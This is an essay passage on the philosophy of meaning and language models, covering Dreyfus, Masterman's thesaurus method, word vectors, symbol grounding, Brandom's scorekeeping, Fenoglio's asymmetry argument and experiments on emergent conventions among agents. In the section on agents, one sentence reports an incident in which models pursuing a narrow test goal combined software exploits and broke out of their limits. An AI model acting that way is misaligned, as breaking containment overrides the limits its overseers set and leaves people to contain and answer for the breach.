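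The argument from know-how therefore counts only against hand-written facts and rules, and Dreyfus regarded networks as the way to avoid it. The regress argument is limited in the same way. Training has already determined how strongly each part of a network's input affects its output, so the network does not consult one stored rule to decide whether another is relevant. Dreyfus did argue that a learning system would face a version of the problem, because it would have to gather statistics on impossibly many combinations of features. That was a prediction about what is feasible in practice, and the success of language models is strong evidence against it. The holism argument rules out a vocabulary of facts with fixed significance, but a model that computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word does not need one.

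His doubts about needs and bodies apply to a trained network as much as to a knowledge base. He wrote that human beings have no rule for how satisfying each action is, because their needs, desires and emotions give them a direct sense of whether they are behaving appropriately. He added that these may depend on having a vulnerable body and being brought up in a culture. Neither kind of system gets tired or needs anything, although a network can learn which answers people approve of. Winograd and Flores's point about commitment also applies to both, because neither has to live with having broken a promise.

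## The view that patterns of language use carry the background

Margaret Masterman, a student of Wittgenstein, used his ideas to design a method of machine translation before Dreyfus used them to argue against AI. According to Sowa (2006), in *Review of Language, Cohesion and Form*, she was one of six students whose notes from Wittgenstein's 1933–34 course became *The Blue Book*. In that book, Wittgenstein describes thinking as "the activity of operating with signs". Philosophers still disagree about whether such remarks make him an ally or an opponent of AI. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues against Dreyfus that he is an ally.

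According to King's College London, Masterman founded the Cambridge Language Research Unit in 1954 as an informal discussion group. It became a funded research unit after a conference in October 1956, and its members included the linguist Michael Halliday and the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones. They wanted a translation program to handle unforeseen uses of words, such as a new metaphor.

### Choosing a sense by overlap

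Masterman's tool was a thesaurus. *Roget's Thesaurus* sorts English words and phrases under about a thousand numbered topics, or "heads", and a word with several uses appears under several heads. Masterman (1959) defined a thesaurus as a language classified as a set of contexts, where a context is a single use of a word. She regarded the set as infinite, because people keep inventing new uses, but the heads group these uses into a finite number of classes.

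To choose the sense of a word, the method looks for a head that the word shares with its neighbours. One example in Masterman (1957), in *The Thesaurus in Syntax and Semantics*, is the phrase "flowering plant". The index to Roget lists eight heads for "plant", including 545 for a trick, 633 for tools and 367 for vegetable life. It lists twelve for "flowering", including 734 for prospering, 845 for beauty and, again, 367. The program keeps only what the two sets have in common, which logicians write with the sign ∩:

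{184, 300, 367, 371, 545, 633, 716, 780} ∩ {5, 127, 131, 161, 367, 556, 559, 648, 734, 845, 847, 873} = {367}

"Plant" therefore means the kind that grows. The program can then search the chosen heads for a better translation. It improved "forest and fruit-bearing essences", a word-for-word rendering from Italian, by replacing "essences" with "examples" or "specimens". It could also make a translation worse, as when it changed the correct "particularly interesting" to "What's the matter?"

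In *Agricola Incurvo Terram Dimovit Aratro* (1957), Masterman, Needham and colleagues tried the method on a line of Virgil about a farmer breaking the ground with a curved plough. They had no computer, so they worked by hand with paper lists. They split the Latin words into pieces and gave each piece its heads. The piece "terr-" has two unrelated sets of heads because it occurs in both the word for earth and the word for frightening. Its heads "Region" and "Land" also occurred among the heads for the two halves of "agricola" (farmer), but "Fear" and "Alarm" occurred nowhere else in the line, so the frightening sense dropped out and the output for "terr-" was "ground, soil".

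Roget listed corkscrews under "Convolution" but not ploughs, so the researchers had to add ploughs themselves. Spärck Jones wrote in a 1986 introduction to the experiment that the method assumes a text must repeat itself to be comprehensible. The method also ignores how words are arranged, so it cannot give "pen" different senses in Bar-Hillel's two sentences about the pen and the inkstand. The Unit later moved back towards formal encoding, replacing the thesaurus with a small artificial language of basic concepts that it combined into structured formulas (Spärck Jones, 2007, *Semantic primitives*).

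### Similarity of use as a number

A thesaurus depends on its compiler's judgement of which uses belong together. Priss and Old, in *Revisiting the Potentialities of a Mechanical Thesaurus*, consider how Roget's time and social position affect the results of Masterman's procedures. Counting which words occur near each other offers a way to do without a compiler. The British linguist J. R. Firth, under whom Halliday had studied, wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." If he is right, a program can compare the meanings of two words by comparing the words that occur around them.

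Suppose a program counts how often each of four words occurs near "paper", "write" and "baby" in a small collection of texts. The counts are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | paper | write | baby |
|---|---|---|---|
| pencil | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| quill | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| cradle | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| pen | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each row is a vector. The usual measure of similarity multiplies two rows column by column, adds the products, and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The row for "pencil" has length √(9 + 16) = 5. "Quill" and "cradle" also have length 5, and "pen" has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3.

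- Pencil and quill: (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- Pencil and cradle: 0/25 = 0
- Pen and pencil: (2×3 + 2×4 + 1×0) / (3×5) = 14/15 = 0.93
- Pen and cradle: (2×0 + 2×0 + 1×5) / (3×5) = 5/15 = 0.33

A score of 1 means two words appear alongside the same words in the same proportions, and 0 means they have no neighbouring words in common. "Pencil" and "quill" come out as similar even if no text ever mentions them together.

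The row for "pen" combines several occurrences about writing with one about a playpen. Because the table gives "pen" the same vector everywhere, the word stays close to "pencil" even in the story about Little John's toy box. If someone separated the two uses by hand, the writing pen would have the row (2, 2, 0), with a similarity of 0.99 to "pencil" and 0 to "cradle". The playpen would have the row (0, 0, 1), with a similarity of 0 to "pencil" and 1 to "cradle".

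Present language models make this separation without anyone listing the senses. A model starts with one vector for "pen" and revises it in many steps. At each step it adds in a blend of the vectors of other words in the text. The weights in the blend vary with the words, and training settles how the model calculates them. For example, suppose that "toddler" has the row (0, 0, 5) and that a sentence gives "pen" and "toddler" equal weight:

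0.5 × (2, 2, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 5) = (1, 1, 3)

The similarity of this new vector to "cradle" is 15/(√11 × 5) = 0.90, and to "pencil" it is 7/(√11 × 5) = 0.42, so "pen" in this sentence is now closer to "cradle" than to "pencil". Real vectors have thousands of places, none of which corresponds to a single labelled word, and the calculations between steps are more elaborate. The model also takes account of word order, so Bar-Hillel's two sentences lead to different vectors for "pen".

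This comes close to what Masterman wanted. Because the model calculates a vector for each occurrence of a word, it does not have to choose from senses prepared in advance, and it can produce a suitable vector for a new use. A program with fixed rules about pens fails on Dreyfus's example "The idea is in the pen", but this method has no special difficulty with it.

It is less clear that a word's pattern of occurrence with other words amounts to its use in Wittgenstein's sense. *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* applies to these models a distinction from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars that helps show where the two differ. Some moves in a language-game go from words to words, as when someone infers that a thing is coloured from the statement that it is red. Others go from the world to words, as when someone sees a red thing and says "red", or from words to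 action, as when the builder's assistant hears "slab" and brings one. A collection of texts contains moves from words to words, but it contains seeing and fetching only as people have described them.

### Whether words need a link to things

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this gap the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each word leads only to other words, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised the same problem for language models, arguing that text supplies only the form of language.

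Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, replies that the problem does not arise for language models. The argument runs as follows:

1. Harnad's target was Fodor's hypothesis of an inner language of thought. Nobody uses its symbols in public or corrects anyone's use of them, so something else has to give them meaning.
2. The problem extends to ordinary words only on correspondence theories, which hold that a word has meaning because it corresponds to something in the world. Wittgenstein found this picture in Augustine.
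3. On a pragmatist theory, a sentence has meaning because a community has norms for using it correctly. People can use "This is a dog" to claim that the animal in front of them is a dog, and no such norm exists for "tkr br drkg".
4. People who follow these norms leave patterns in what they write, and a language model can infer the norms from the patterns.
5. The vectors inside a model would need grounding only if they worked like the symbols of an inner language, and there is no good reason to think that they do.

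This view depends largely on whether a model can infer norms from patterns. A record of what people wrote may not settle what they should write, because a finite set of examples fits more than one rule, as Wittgenstein's example of the pupil shows. But texts also record people correcting each other, defining terms and arguing over usage, so a model can learn from more than correct examples. Gubelmann adds that models have repeatedly succeeded at tasks that a correspondence theory predicts a model trained on text cannot do. These successes are good evidence that text carries much more of the background than Dreyfus expected. They do not refute correspondence theories, because defenders can say that a model performs well without meaning anything.

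Gubelmann's case against an inner language is weaker than it was in 2024. Fodor inferred an inner language from two abilities. People can produce endlessly many new sentences, and their thoughts are systematically related, so they can draw valid inferences of the same form about any subject. Gubelmann saw no solid evidence that language models had either ability and thought them poor at deduction. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem makes that assessment hard to maintain. The proof does not settle the question, because a network might reason well without anything like inner symbols. But Gubelmann accepted that the argument would need to be reconsidered if research gave decisive reasons to posit such symbols, and language models now have the abilities that Fodor relied on.

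Gubelmann leaves open whether language models can understand meaning, and claims only that researchers can stop worrying about symbol grounding. On a pragmatist theory, the words in a model's output have meaning because English speakers have a use for them. The words on a printed notice have meaning for the same reason, even though the notice does not understand them.

### Training against the facts

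The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that the problem is real and that some language models solve it. Their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; final journal version 2026), first distinguishes five things that researchers call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored images, sounds and movements |
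| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The other speaker's understanding of the word |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a knowledge base |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to the animals themselves. The other four connect one representation to another, so Harnad's learner still has only the dictionary. The two philosophers therefore deny that a camera or a robot body would solve the problem by itself, since a picture of a dog also needs something to make it a picture of a dog.

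This account of referential grounding comes from philosophers who study how brain states can be about things. To be about a thing, a state must carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire, and must have the function of carrying that information because evolution or learning preserved the state for doing so. Similarly, hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier animals with hearts alive. A state with such a function can be mistaken, whereas smoke cannot. For example, certain cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, and they misrepresent what a person is looking at when an optical illusion makes them respond to an edge that isn't there.

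Language models meet the information condition indirectly. People write about the world, so their texts carry information about it, and a model trained on those texts carries some of that information too. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend entirely on what others have said or written, but they are still about uranium.

The function condition is harder to meet, because a model at first learns only to predict the next word, and success at that task is measured only against text. Developers usually then train the model further. In the simplest version, judges compare two answers to a question and prefer the more accurate one, and training makes the preferred answer more probable. Suppose a model tends to name Sydney as the capital of Australia because "Sydney" and "Australia" so often occur together. Judges prefer "Canberra", and training strengthens whatever inside the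 model leads to that answer. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the strengthened states now have the function of tracking a fact about Australia. A trained model can still give false answers, but on this account its states are then failing to perform their function.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that this further training is too minor to give models meaning they would otherwise lack, since they are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs is a separate question from whether its states are about anything. A simple animal can have states that represent its surroundings, while a sophisticated machine might have none.

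Their theory has an awkward consequence, which they accept. If an untrained model happened to have exactly the same parameters as a trained one, it would give the same answers, but its states would refer to nothing because they would have no history. Anyone who follows Wittgenstein in looking for meaning in use will find this hard to accept, since people could use the two models in all the same ways.

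Like Gubelmann, the two philosophers do not claim that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. The achievement is limited, but it would mean that a model's statements can be true or false in their own right, and not only because a reader interprets them.

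### Whose contact with the world?

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the model's connection to the world belongs to the people who rate its answers. The article appeared in 2026, although its journal issue is dated 2023, and it answers a 2025 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper. Cojocariu agrees that the theory of functions works for a frog. A frog that mistakes shadows for flies goes hungry, so its contact with the world corrects its errors, and the frog itself needs to eat the flies it represents. In factuality training, a person compares an answer with what they believe and sends back a preference. That person has experience of the world, but the model receives only an adjustment that makes similar text more or less likely.

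Cojocariu uses the example of settlers who take a language model to Mars to show that the model's states follow changes in what people write, unlike the frog's, which follow the fly. Gravity on Mars is about 38% of Earth's, so the settlers' sense of "heavy" changes, and "outside" comes to mean a place without breathable air. The model still suggests stepping outside for some fresh air, and will do so until it has text from people who live on Mars.

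The Mars example is weaker than it seems. A person on Earth who had never heard of the settlement might give the same bad advice, and everyone would agree that they meant something by "outside" and were wrong about Mars. A model that gives out-of-date advice is also wrong, and only something with content can be wrong. Cojocariu's comparison with the frog is stronger. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare models with people who know uranium only by hearsay, but those people know many other things firsthand. In a 2026 summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière call the models' complete dependence on human intermediaries a substantial difference from the biological case.

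The objection also assumes that all the correction comes from human judges. Developers now train models on tasks that a computer can check, for instance by running a program to see whether it works. People choose those tests, but no one's opinion decides whether the program passes. Some models that control robots learn from images, instructions and the robot's own positions and movements, and training preserves the internal states that help an action succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard these as the most interesting recent cases, because perception, action and success are part of the same training. Such a robot is much closer to the frog, although it doesn't depend on its actions for food.

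Cojocariu also argues that text can never be enough because writing about fire conveys what people can share but leaves out what it was like for the writer to encounter one. This part of the argument is hard to reconcile with Wittgenstein's remarks about the beetle in the box. If the private side of an experience does not settle what "fire" means in English, a model that lacks it need not lack the word's shared meaning. People's public dealings with fire, such as warning children away from it, cooking on it and putting it out, do bear on that meaning. A model trained only on text has descriptions of these activities but takes no part in them.

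### What text alone supplies

Experiments can show how much of the world a network recovers from records of what people did. The clearest case concerns Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next legal move from game transcripts, which list the squares in the order players used them. The network's only training data were these transcripts, which did not state the rules or describe the board.

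The network nevertheless developed an internal record of the board position. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that this record marked each square as belonging to the player about to move, belonging to the opponent, or empty. When they changed a square in the record from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to match. This rules out the suggestion that the network merely stored common sequences of moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière take the result as evidence that predicting text can by itself give internal states the function of tracking something besides text. They limit the claim to narrow domains because ordinary life lacks Othello's fixed board and exact rules.

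For ordinary concepts, the results are mixed. Qihui Xu and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by language models, including GPT-4. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500. The models agreed with people most on scales that have little to do with the senses, such as how emotionally arousing a word is. They agreed less on how far people experience a thing by sight, touch or smell, and least on which part of the body people use to act on it. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the scales related to vision.

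Dreyfus would have predicted this order, since he thought the know-how of handling things was the hardest part of the background to state. But the models are several generations old, and a rating is a verbal report, so a low score could also mean that people seldom write down which part of the body they use. One contributor to *Vector Grounding?* (2023), an online exchange, compared language models to blind people, who know the visual world through what sighted people tell them. The comparison suits vision better than bodily action, because blind people still walk, grip and lift.

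Cojocariu reports a related pattern in language models' vectors. Sentences about a particular encounter, such as "The dog jumped onto the couch", lie close together, while general statements, such as "Dogs are social animals", are more spread out. Cojocariu gives no figures and interprets the pattern as a trace of the writers' experience, but it fits equally well with the view that text passes on what experience teaches.

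Evidence that a model's states track the world would not show that the model shares people's concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière now take seriously the possibility that a model's concepts are partly "alien", because its training and standards of success differ so much from those of a human upbringing. It might track features that are useful for prediction but have no word in any human language. Its words would then be about the same world as its users' words without meaning quite the same things.

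## The view that modelling a practice is not taking part in it

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's words can refer to things, but they do not claim that the model is a speaker. People's promises, complaints, directions and jokes leave traces in writing, and a model learns these traces well enough to produce convincing new ones. Many philosophers who follow Wittgenstein hold that this does not mean the model takes part in the language-games that produced the original traces.

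### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller's 2020 paper contains the best-known version of this objection. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

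The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult that she has invented and asks for B's opinion. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" stands for, but B used to praise messages with similar wording, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" and A is satisfied. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has no idea what she needs. Bender and Koller concluded that its earlier replies made sense only because A gave them meaning.

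The story wrongly predicts that a system trained only on text will fail when somebody needs help with a new practical problem. Current models give usable advice about bears and sticks, partly because they have learned from far more than two people's small talk. Good advice does not refute the story's claim about meaning, though. For Bender and Koller, the meaning of an expression is its relation to what a speaker intends to do with it, and such intentions concern things outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so a system trained only on text never encounters the intentions.

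Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, object that a strict separation of form and meaning makes it hard to explain how language models produce text that is both new and sensible if they compute over form alone. They accept that use in Wittgenstein's sense is more than statistics about a body of text. But they argue that writing is part of what people do with words, so a model of written language captures some meaning, though incompletely and with distortion.

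They illustrate this with a survey that asked people whether they had had strange or unfamiliar experiences during the Covid pandemic. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answered the same question by describing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus. The answer has the form of a report because many people have written such reports, and a reader can easily sympathise with it, but nobody had the experience or was reporting one.

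### Context and co-text

Durt (2025), in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text*, distinguishes co-text, the text around a word, from context in the broad sense, which also includes the situation, the speaker's purpose, the reader's interests and the world they share. "This is a very insightful paper" can be sincere praise or sarcasm, depending on who says it to whom and why. A language model by itself has only co-text, because it relates symbols to other symbols.

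The computer scientist Christopher Manning argued that relations between words are enough for some meaning. Someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, an Indian wind instrument, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, has some idea of what the word means. Manning inferred that language models, which learn an immense number of such connections, also learn meanings. Durt replies that the comparison helps people only because they already know what some of the other words mean, and that they experienced the world before they learned words. A child can learn "cat" from a single example because the furry animal is already part of the child's surroundings, and because the child has already learned to follow what other people are doing when they show things.

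Durt also explains why models nevertheless do so well. Text about the shehnai comes from people who play instruments and listen to them, and these activities shaped the patterns in what they wrote. Co-text can therefore make up for much of the missing context, especially when a human reader supplies the rest. Durt and colleagues compare a language to a glove that hands have shaped through use and that then guides each hand that slips into it. By this comparison, a language model captures that shape very well but does not take part in the activities that produced it.

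Durt only outlines how much co-text can make up for, and models keep extending the range, so the case against their understanding cannot depend on their mistakes. It depends on the claim that words have meaning only within the broader context. Durt adds that cameras and motors would not give a model this context, because their signals would be more co-text. But this argument would also count against human understanding, since eyes and skin send the brain only signals. Durt therefore needs to explain what a child does with signals that a robot could not do. The cat example suggests one possible answer, that the child is learning to deal with people who respond to what it says and correct it.

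### Keeping score of what people answer for

The American philosopher Robert Brandom worked out what such dealings involve in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On Brandom's account, a person who asserts something takes on a commitment to the claim and whatever follows from it. Others may ask whether the person has an entitlement, or right, to make the claim. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. The term comes from Lewis, whose conversational score recorded such things as which cat is most salient. Brandom's score instead records what each speaker has to answer for.

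Suppose that Ana and Ben are planning an afternoon out. The table gives Ben's score for Ana.

| What happens | Ana's commitments | Ana's entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| Ana tells Ben that the museum is open today | The museum is open today, so it is not shut for repairs | She has it by default, since nobody has objected |
| Ben objects that today is Monday and that the museum closes on Mondays | No change, but Ben now has two commitments of his own | She lacks it until she answers him |
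| Ana says that the museum's website announces a special opening for the public holiday | She adds that today is a holiday and that the website says this | She has it again, because she has given a reason |
| Ben tells Carla that the museum is open | No change, but Ben now has the same commitment | She keeps it, and if Carla objects, Ben can refer her to Ana |
| All three find the door locked | She has to withdraw her claim | She loses it, and Ben will check her next claim about opening hours |

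Ben's objection counts as a challenge because he makes claims that conflict with Ana's. Each person also keeps a separate score, so if Carla knew the website was out of date, she would deny Ana's entitlement when Ben restored it. On this account, Ben understands what Ana said if he can tell what follows from it, what would count against it and what would justify it.

Ben could have asked a chatbot instead of Ana. It might have made the same claim, answered his objection by citing the website and apologised when he reported that the door was locked. The transcripts of the two conversations might look the same.

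### Three conditions on the human side

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that Ben's exchange with the chatbot would still be a different kind of language-game, because one side would do all the scorekeeping. Three conditions define the asymmetry:

1. Only people enforce correctness. Ben judges whether the chatbot's answer is right, by standards that come from human practices.
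2. Only people have commitments and bear the consequences. If Ben acts on a wrong answer, the responsibility falls on him and on those who provided the chatbot.
3. An output has standing only if people take it up. An answer that nobody reads is not a move in the game, and an answer that Ben reads and rejects is a move only because he assessed it.

Fenoglio does not regard conversation with a machine as an illusion. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that communication is complete when the receiver understands an utterance, whatever went on in the sender, and Elena Esposito extended this idea to algorithms. A chatbot's sentences can therefore circulate among people and change what they do, though in Fenoglio's view the chatbot never makes a claim.

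Developers say that a model "hallucinates" when it fluently states something false. Fenoglio thinks the word is misleading, because the model never undertook to be accurate, and the trouble starts when a reader assumes an entitlement that does not exist. Training a model on human judgements builds some of people's assessments into it, but Fenoglio denies that this makes the model an assessor. Fenoglio also points out that an experienced programmer gets sound software from a model, while a novice using the same model gets code that looks right but fails. This difference will probably shrink as programs get better at testing their own code. But Fenoglio holds that the three conditions do not depend on how capable a model is, and that greater capability makes them easier to forget.

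### A criterion that no behaviour can meet

Fenoglio considers research on self-knowledge the most direct challenge to this view. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a running model and examined how this changed the model's reports about its own state. Lindsey found a limited and very unreliable form of introspection. Fenoglio answers that even reliable introspection would not matter, because the criterion concerns a system's position, not its behaviour. Under this criterion, a speaker must belong to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction it, and in which it bears the consequences. No behavioural evidence can satisfy the criterion, and Fenoglio says this is "by design rather than by evasion".

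Many familiar statuses work this way. Nobody can tell from the paper and ink alone that a banknote is money, because its value depends on what people do with it. Two actors who say wedding vows perfectly on stage do not become married. If being a speaker is a status of this kind, Fenoglio has discovered something about it, and a high score on a conversation test is the wrong sort of evidence that a system is a speaker.

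However, Fenoglio's argument does not show that machines lack the status. It relies on Kripke's reading of the rule-following remarks, which Baker and Hacker reject. Even if Kripke is right, his argument is about isolated individuals, whether people or machines, and a language model in daily use isn't isolated. Many people question its answers, accept some and reject others. Kripke's argument implies that we can learn the model's status only by observing those exchanges.

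The requirement that the scorekeepers be human is a stipulation, since Brandom's terms apply to anyone who can take on, attribute and assess commitments. Under Fenoglio's condition about standing, two machines could do everything Ana and Ben did without making a single claim, and the idea of scorekeeping does not require that result. Fenoglio also writes that a model cannot have learned the reasons behind its trainers' preferences, because "there is nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". But on Fenoglio's own account, reasons do not reside inside people either, because they belong to the practice of giving and asking for them.

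Behaviour also affects which statuses people grant. Parents start holding children to their promises once the children can keep them. A machine's abilities might not make it a participant in the practice, but they could be a good reason to accept it as one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could accept machines this way, but calls the asymmetry more than a temporary limit of the technology. These positions are compatible only if the three conditions describe how people now treat machines. The law already lets a company, which has no mind, make promises and be sued for breaking them. Fenoglio's criterion is mostly a discovery about present practice, but using it to limit what any machine could become is a stipulation.

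### Melancholic euphoria

Beran describes the same gap from the user's side. He asked several versions of ChatGPT for songs with a quality he calls "melancholic euphoria", and gave Stereolab's "Pack Yr Romantic Mind" as an example. The chatbot explained that the song combined upbeat elements with haunting undertones, which told him little, and suggested songs he thought missed the point, such as Radiohead's "Karma Police". Later versions made fewer blunders, but their best suggestions were songs he already knew.

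Beran's friends cannot define melancholic euphoria either, and their suggestions are not always better. But friends laugh at a bad suggestion and keep trying, and sometimes they find a song they all agree is right. Beran attributes the difference to trust. Friends urge one another to be clearer, make fun of one another's rambling and hold one another accountable. A chatbot can print a request to be clearer, but Beran does not count this as urging, and he does not know what it would be like for ChatGPT to let him down as a friend can. He compares himself to Wittgenstein's diarist, for whom whatever seems right is right.

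This is one listener's experience with models that are now several generations old, and a present model might well suggest better songs. Beran writes about the attitudes people can take towards chatbots, and says explicitly that he is not making a claim about what chatbots can do. He allows that people might come to trust them, so his position is more open to change than Fenoglio's. His account is most persuasive where nothing outside the conversation can settle the matter. It is less persuasive when a user misremembers which band recorded a song, because a chatbot can point out the mistake and the user can check the album cover, whether or not there is any trust between them.

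### Conventions among language models

If taking part in a practice requires partners who respond to one another's moves, other machines might serve as the partners. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether copies of a language model would settle on a convention that nobody had imposed. They trace their approach to Wittgenstein. In each trial, a program repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five rounds and was told to maximise its own points, with no mention of a group.

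With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using a single letter by round 15. Populations of 200 also reached agreement. The groups developed preferences that their members lacked at the start. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of their first moves, consistent with chance, but in 56.3% of their third moves. This happened because agents that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, went back to M 84.8% of the time, while agents with the same history but the letters swapped went back to Q only 45.1% of the time.

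Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that the conventions were spontaneous. They claim that the simulation's code reduces an agent's list of options to the last successful one, which makes agreement almost inevitable. They also suspect that the models' training data covered such games. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Fewer predicted that the whole group would converge.

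*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that an agent has to adapt to whichever conventions it meets, so knowing the game does not tell it which letter to choose. The measured choices support this. Agents that had succeeded once repeated the winning letter 99.4% of the time, and agents that had failed switched 97.3% of the time, which by itself would push a group towards agreement. Prior knowledge might explain why the agents coordinate, but not why they drift towards M. Nor would it disqualify them as players. Barrie and Törnberg themselves note that economics students, who have read about coordination games, are more likely to reach the expected outcome.

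For Fenoglio, the result is a stable pattern that becomes a norm only when people treat it as one. In another experiment, Ashery and colleagues let a population agree on a letter, then added agents that always used the other one and measured what share of dissenters it took to overturn the agreement. The share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. With Llama 3.1, some populations abandoned the weaker letter without any dissenters. An agent that meets a dissenter loses points and usually changes its own choice. It cannot tell the dissenter that the letter was wrong, and the game gives it no reason to. The agents share a regularity and adjust to one another, but none of them treats a departure from it as a mistake.

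### Codes that agents learn from reward

The suspicion that models are repeating what they have read does not apply to agents that have never seen human text. Experiments with such agents build on the signalling game that Lewis described in 1969. In its simplest form, according to *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a speaker sends a signal that corresponds to a state of the world, a hearer acts on the signal, and both receive a payoff if the action is right. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026) credits the philosopher Brian Skyrms with showing in 2010 that signals can acquire settled uses in this way without prior agreement.

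In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of small neural networks on a harder version. Each agent sees its own private state, which has three possible values, only once. For ten steps, both agents must act correctly on their own state and on their partner's. At each step an agent can send one of six tokens or stay silent, and sending a token slightly reduces the reward. Nothing specifies which token goes with which state.

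The researchers trained ten pairs from scratch. Without messages, agents acted correctly on their partner's state a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. With messages, they did so 91.1% of the time. No two pairs developed the same code. When the researchers matched agents from different pairs, messages gave no benefit on average, and in 51 of 90 combinations they made results worse because the receiver took the token to mean the wrong state. Each trained pair therefore had right and wrong uses for its tokens, which the partners had settled themselves.

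The agents also learned to repair their messages. After sending a message, an agent received a copy of it, which the program replaced with a random token a quarter of the time. When the researchers forced the copy to be wrong, the chance that the agent would speak at the next step rose by 23 percentage points. The partner's accuracy was 11 points higher with the new message than with an unrelated token from the same sender. Control agents received copies of their own tokens from other episodes and almost completely ignored errors in them. The repairs were therefore responses to what the agent had just tried to send.

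A thermostat also corrects itself, but nobody thinks it follows a norm. Wu and Xiao reply that a person chooses the thermostat's setting, whereas their agents compare the copy with a message of their own. Fenoglio could answer that people wrote the reward, and the repairs follow it closely. An agent responded strongly to an error at the first step but hardly at all by the third, when its partner already knew its state and a repair would bring little benefit. That fits a trained response to reward, although people also let a slip pass when everyone has understood. The experiment goes further than the naming game because an agent detects when its own message has gone wrong and corrects it. The agents' code has correct and incorrect uses, but neither agent can object to what the other sent or ask for a reason.

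### Agents that are corrected and keep records

Language models can challenge a claim and give reasons, and many now work as agents that carry out long tasks for a user. Whether they meet any of Fenoglio's conditions depends partly on what happens when somebody corrects them. A correction in an ordinary chat lasts only as long as it stays in the text the model receives, because it does not change the model's weights. Some agents, however, keep notes. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two language-model agents play a signalling game for 200 rounds. After each round, both agents learn whether the choice was right, and each writes a memory that the program adds to its next instructions.

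In *What Does It Mean When We Say*, a student essay that draws on the philosopher Stanley Cavell, Zhou thinks that a model might begin to take responsibility for its words if it kept changing its own parameters in response to other people. An agent's written notes partly serve this purpose, since a correction on Monday can affect what the agent does on Friday. Agents can also test their own work and fix errors before anyone sees them. People choose most of those tests, but they are no longer the only ones who enforce correctness. In Wu and Xiao's experiment, people did not even choose which token was correct.

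Agents meet the accountability condition only weakly. If an agent keeps a record of what it told a user, the user can hold it to that statement, demand a reason and get a retraction. The user can also stop relying on it, as Ben stopped relying on Ana about opening hours. More serious consequences fall on people. Fenoglio discusses an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026, in which models pursuing a narrow goal in a test combined several software exploits and broke out of their limits. People had chosen the goal, the permissions and the limits, and people contained the breach and answered for it.

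No agent can meet the condition about standing, because of how Fenoglio defines it. If two agents agreed on a delivery date and sent a truck, Fenoglio would say that their exchange had effects but no standing until a person took it up. Since the definition rules agents out in advance, we learn nothing about agents from their failure to meet the condition.

Accountability is still the condition that matters most in practice. An agent that buys museum tickets for Ben can keep the receipt, admit that it misread the opening hours and apply for a refund. But if the refund never arrives, Ben has to complain to the company that runs the agent.

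## Whether common sense is a stock of facts

Common sense is the everyday knowledge that people expect of one another without stating it, and the four positions lead to different predictions about it. If it consists of facts, a large enough team could write them down as formulas. If Dreyfus is right that it is mostly know-how, a program could store any number of facts and still lack it. If it lies in patterns of language use, a language model should have learned it from text. Those who emphasize participation in a practice can add that people also hold one another to common sense, so a test of knowledge measures only part of it.

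### Cyc

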